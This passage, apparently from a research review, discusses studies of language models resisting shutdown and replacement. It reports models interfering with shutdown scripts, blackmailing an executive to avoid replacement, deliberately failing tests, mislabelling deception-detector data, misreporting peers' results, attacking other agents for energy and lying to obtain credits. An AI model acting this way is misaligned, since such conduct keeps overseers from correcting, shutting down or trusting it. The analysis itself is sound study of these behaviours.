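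When the researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when they explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2 per cent when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter because it counted any response except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Each result below comes from 1,000 runs.

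| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe it so that a newer model can replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

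The two clearest instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the wording mattered. In 89 per cent of the runs where it still failed to comply after the basic instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

Unclear instructions are the explanation that best fits these results. Gemini complied once it had finished the task, and the threat of deletion did not bring resistance back. But the clarified instruction was still in place when the threat was added, so the test doesn't rule out a wish to survive that the instruction outweighed.

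Instrumental self-preservation also remains possible, because the model may have given an explicit order more weight than its task. In that case, clear orders work well for obstacles that people foresee, but less well when the model treats an unforeseen safeguard as an obstacle.

Shortly before the DeepMind results came out, Palisade published its own follow-up tests, in which clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and found it less effective than their own. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that most models became more likely to resist when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. A survival drive doesn't explain this change, because the threat was the same in both places.

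One of Palisade's results supports the view that models resist shutdown out of a concern with survival, or at least with stories about it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that already resisted did so somewhat more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. Yet Schlatter and colleagues also give the unfinished task a large role, titling their 2026 paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which nobody came to harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

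### Anthropic's replacement scenarios

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published tests they had run with Anthropic, using a blackmail scenario like the one in the study of emotion vectors. Each model was given a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

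Most models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. As with the warehouse robot whose successor will deliver the same parcels, a system that protected itself only for the company's sake should have accepted being replaced. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others gave instrumental reasons, though poor ones, arguing that losing them would hurt the company or doubting that the replacement really had the same priorities. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

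Unclear instructions explain less here than in the maths test, because rules against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not prevent it. Imitation of fiction explains more, since a secret affair that comes to light hours before a shutdown is a familiar kind of plot, and hardly anyone would write such emails to a real office assistant.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against the model having knowingly acted out a fiction for its testers, though it could still have been continuing a familiar story without recognising it as fiction. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not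 assign it a belief.

### Larger tests in 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran 6,944 simulated conversations with fifteen models. In each, a simulated person let the agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or give up access to a system. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of conversations. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

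Those figures include behaviour much milder than blackmail. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues accept can be reasonable. Still, in 70 per cent of all the cases they counted, the change the person needed never happened. In 35 per cent, the agent promised to take the necessary step and then didn't, which a test that recorded only what the agents wrote would have missed.

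The most useful part of the study compares scenarios that differ only in who bears the cost of a decision.

| What the agent did | Cost or risk in one version | Rate | Cost or risk in the other version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | A high score leads to its replacement and deletion | 24% | The score has no such consequence | 5% |
| Mislabelled data for training a deception detector | The detector will monitor the agent | 21% | The detector will monitor another agent or a human employee | 7% |
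| Resisted uninstalling itself and erasing its memory | Only the agent's own memory is at stake | 10% | The memory also holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% |
| Resisted a cost cut | The cut removes the agent | 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

The knowledge test and the detector show that consequences for the agent itself can change its behaviour. Carelessness or confusing instructions would not explain this change. A survival drive could, but so could a wish to keep working or imitation of a threatened employee. The clinic's notes and the ordinary tool show that much of what looks like self-preservation protects something else. If the researchers had tested only the agent with the clinic's notes, they might have concluded that it was trying to survive.

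The agents' stated reasons varied with different changes to the stakes. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of conversations, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task roughly halved and cases citing the agent's fate did not change. Stated reasons can be wrong, but here they matched what changed the behaviour, which suggests that it has at least two causes, with different remedies.

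Resistance also varied with the type of decision. Agents resisted most often, at 69 per cent, when they had to give up access or computing power, while their rate of resistance to shutdown was near the middle. If they were driven above all to stay in existence, they should have resisted shutdown more often than a loss of access or computing power. Concern for the task explains this order more easily, because losing access can stop an agent from doing its job just as a shutdown can.

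Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, looked for such behaviour in more ordinary work. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to finish an analysis before its computer went out of service, and could gain time by interfering with the shutdown. Other shortcuts involved taking another team's budget or using an account with extra privileges. Across eight versions of each task, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

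Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Neither stressing that success was critical nor threatening the agent's existence had a comparable effect. This pattern fits agents taking shortcuts to complete tasks better than it fits a survival drive as the main cause.

The gap between 5.1 and 26.4 per cent is weak evidence of how common self-preservation is, because the studies' tests differed. Zhang and colleagues built most of their scenarios to combine several pressures towards self-preservation, and counted stalling as an instance of it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues usually left the model an honest way to finish the task, and many of the shortcuts in their tests had nothing to do with staying in operation.

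### What the models protect

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model favours itself. The model reads the test scores of a system in use and of a better candidate to replace it, then judges whether to make the change. It does this twice, once after being told that it is the system in use and once after being told that it is the candidate. The scores are the same both times, so an impartial judge would give the same answer.

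Models favoured themselves over a successor most when the successor was only slightly better. But the same weights played both the current model and its successor, so the model was siding with a role that the prompt had just given it. Playing an assigned character would explain this preference, but attachment to its own weights would not.

Models also protect other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, such as grading its poor work. The researchers did not ask the models to protect it, and only described, in the prompt or in documents, how the two had worked together. All eight sometimes misreported results, interfered with the shutdown or took other unauthorized steps to save the other model. The models did this even for partners they recognised as uncooperative,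 and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

A purely self-directed drive would not explain why the model saved the other one, since it gained nothing by doing so. The researchers suggested that models might have learned from human writing to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026).

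A later replication makes solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. The researchers replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected people and AI systems. This also counts against Hendrycks's kinship-based expectation that AI systems will favour one another over people. The result fits a learned reluctance to hurt a colleague, although an employer who needs an honest assessment would find the behaviour just as troubling.

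Models that protect others can also protect themselves. The models in Potter and Song's study protected themselves more strongly when another model was present. In the mislabelling test, agents spoiled the data more often to avoid being monitored themselves than to spare another agent.

### Agents that must find energy

In the studies described so far, the threat was that people would shut down or replace the model. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) instead put agents in a grid world where every action used energy. They told each agent in its prompt that it would die if its energy ran out, and that it could share energy with other agents or kill them to take theirs. They did not tell the agent to survive.

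In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

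Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of "genuine survival instincts". But when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They take this to mean that the original attacks were more than game-playing. The drop is at least as good evidence for imitation, since the added sentence changed the setting but not the danger. With six trials in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

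In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure but warned that poison on the way would soon kill them. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time. GPT-4o's caution might come from a survival drive, or from the task itself, because an agent that died first couldn't collect the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival strategies from human writing, an explanation closer to imitation than the word "instinct" suggests.

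In 2026 the company Emergence AI built a much richer world with a town hall, a library and a police station. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of it for 15 days. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had the tools to steal, punch and burn down buildings. The company's own account, *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes in one typical run of each copy.

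| Model behind the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 352 |

The Live Science headline *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* is misleading about these results. All the agents survived both in the world with the most crime and in the one with none, so crime was not necessary for survival. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not take the actions needed to stay alive, which is hard to reconcile with a survival drive in that model. The article also says the models had time to "evolve" distinct personalities. They may have changed over the two weeks, but natural selection among the agents can't explain it, because no new agents were added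 to any of the worlds.

Emergence AI also says that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but began using intimidation and theft in the mixed world. This change looks less dramatic in the paper's figures, which show three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. The paper attributes 237 violations in that world to individual agents, and two Gemini agents committed 216 of them. The company reports a higher total of 352.

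Despite its low crime figure, the all-Claude world had the most confirmed cases of deception of any world. Akkil and colleagues found 18 by checking the agents' messages against their accounts. In nearly all of them, an agent that still had credits to spend told others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent some. This behaviour was selfish because it took resources from others by deceit. The agents could have been reasoning about how to stay in operation or imitating human begging, and the study did not vary the conditions in a way that would separate the two.

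An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, it called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".
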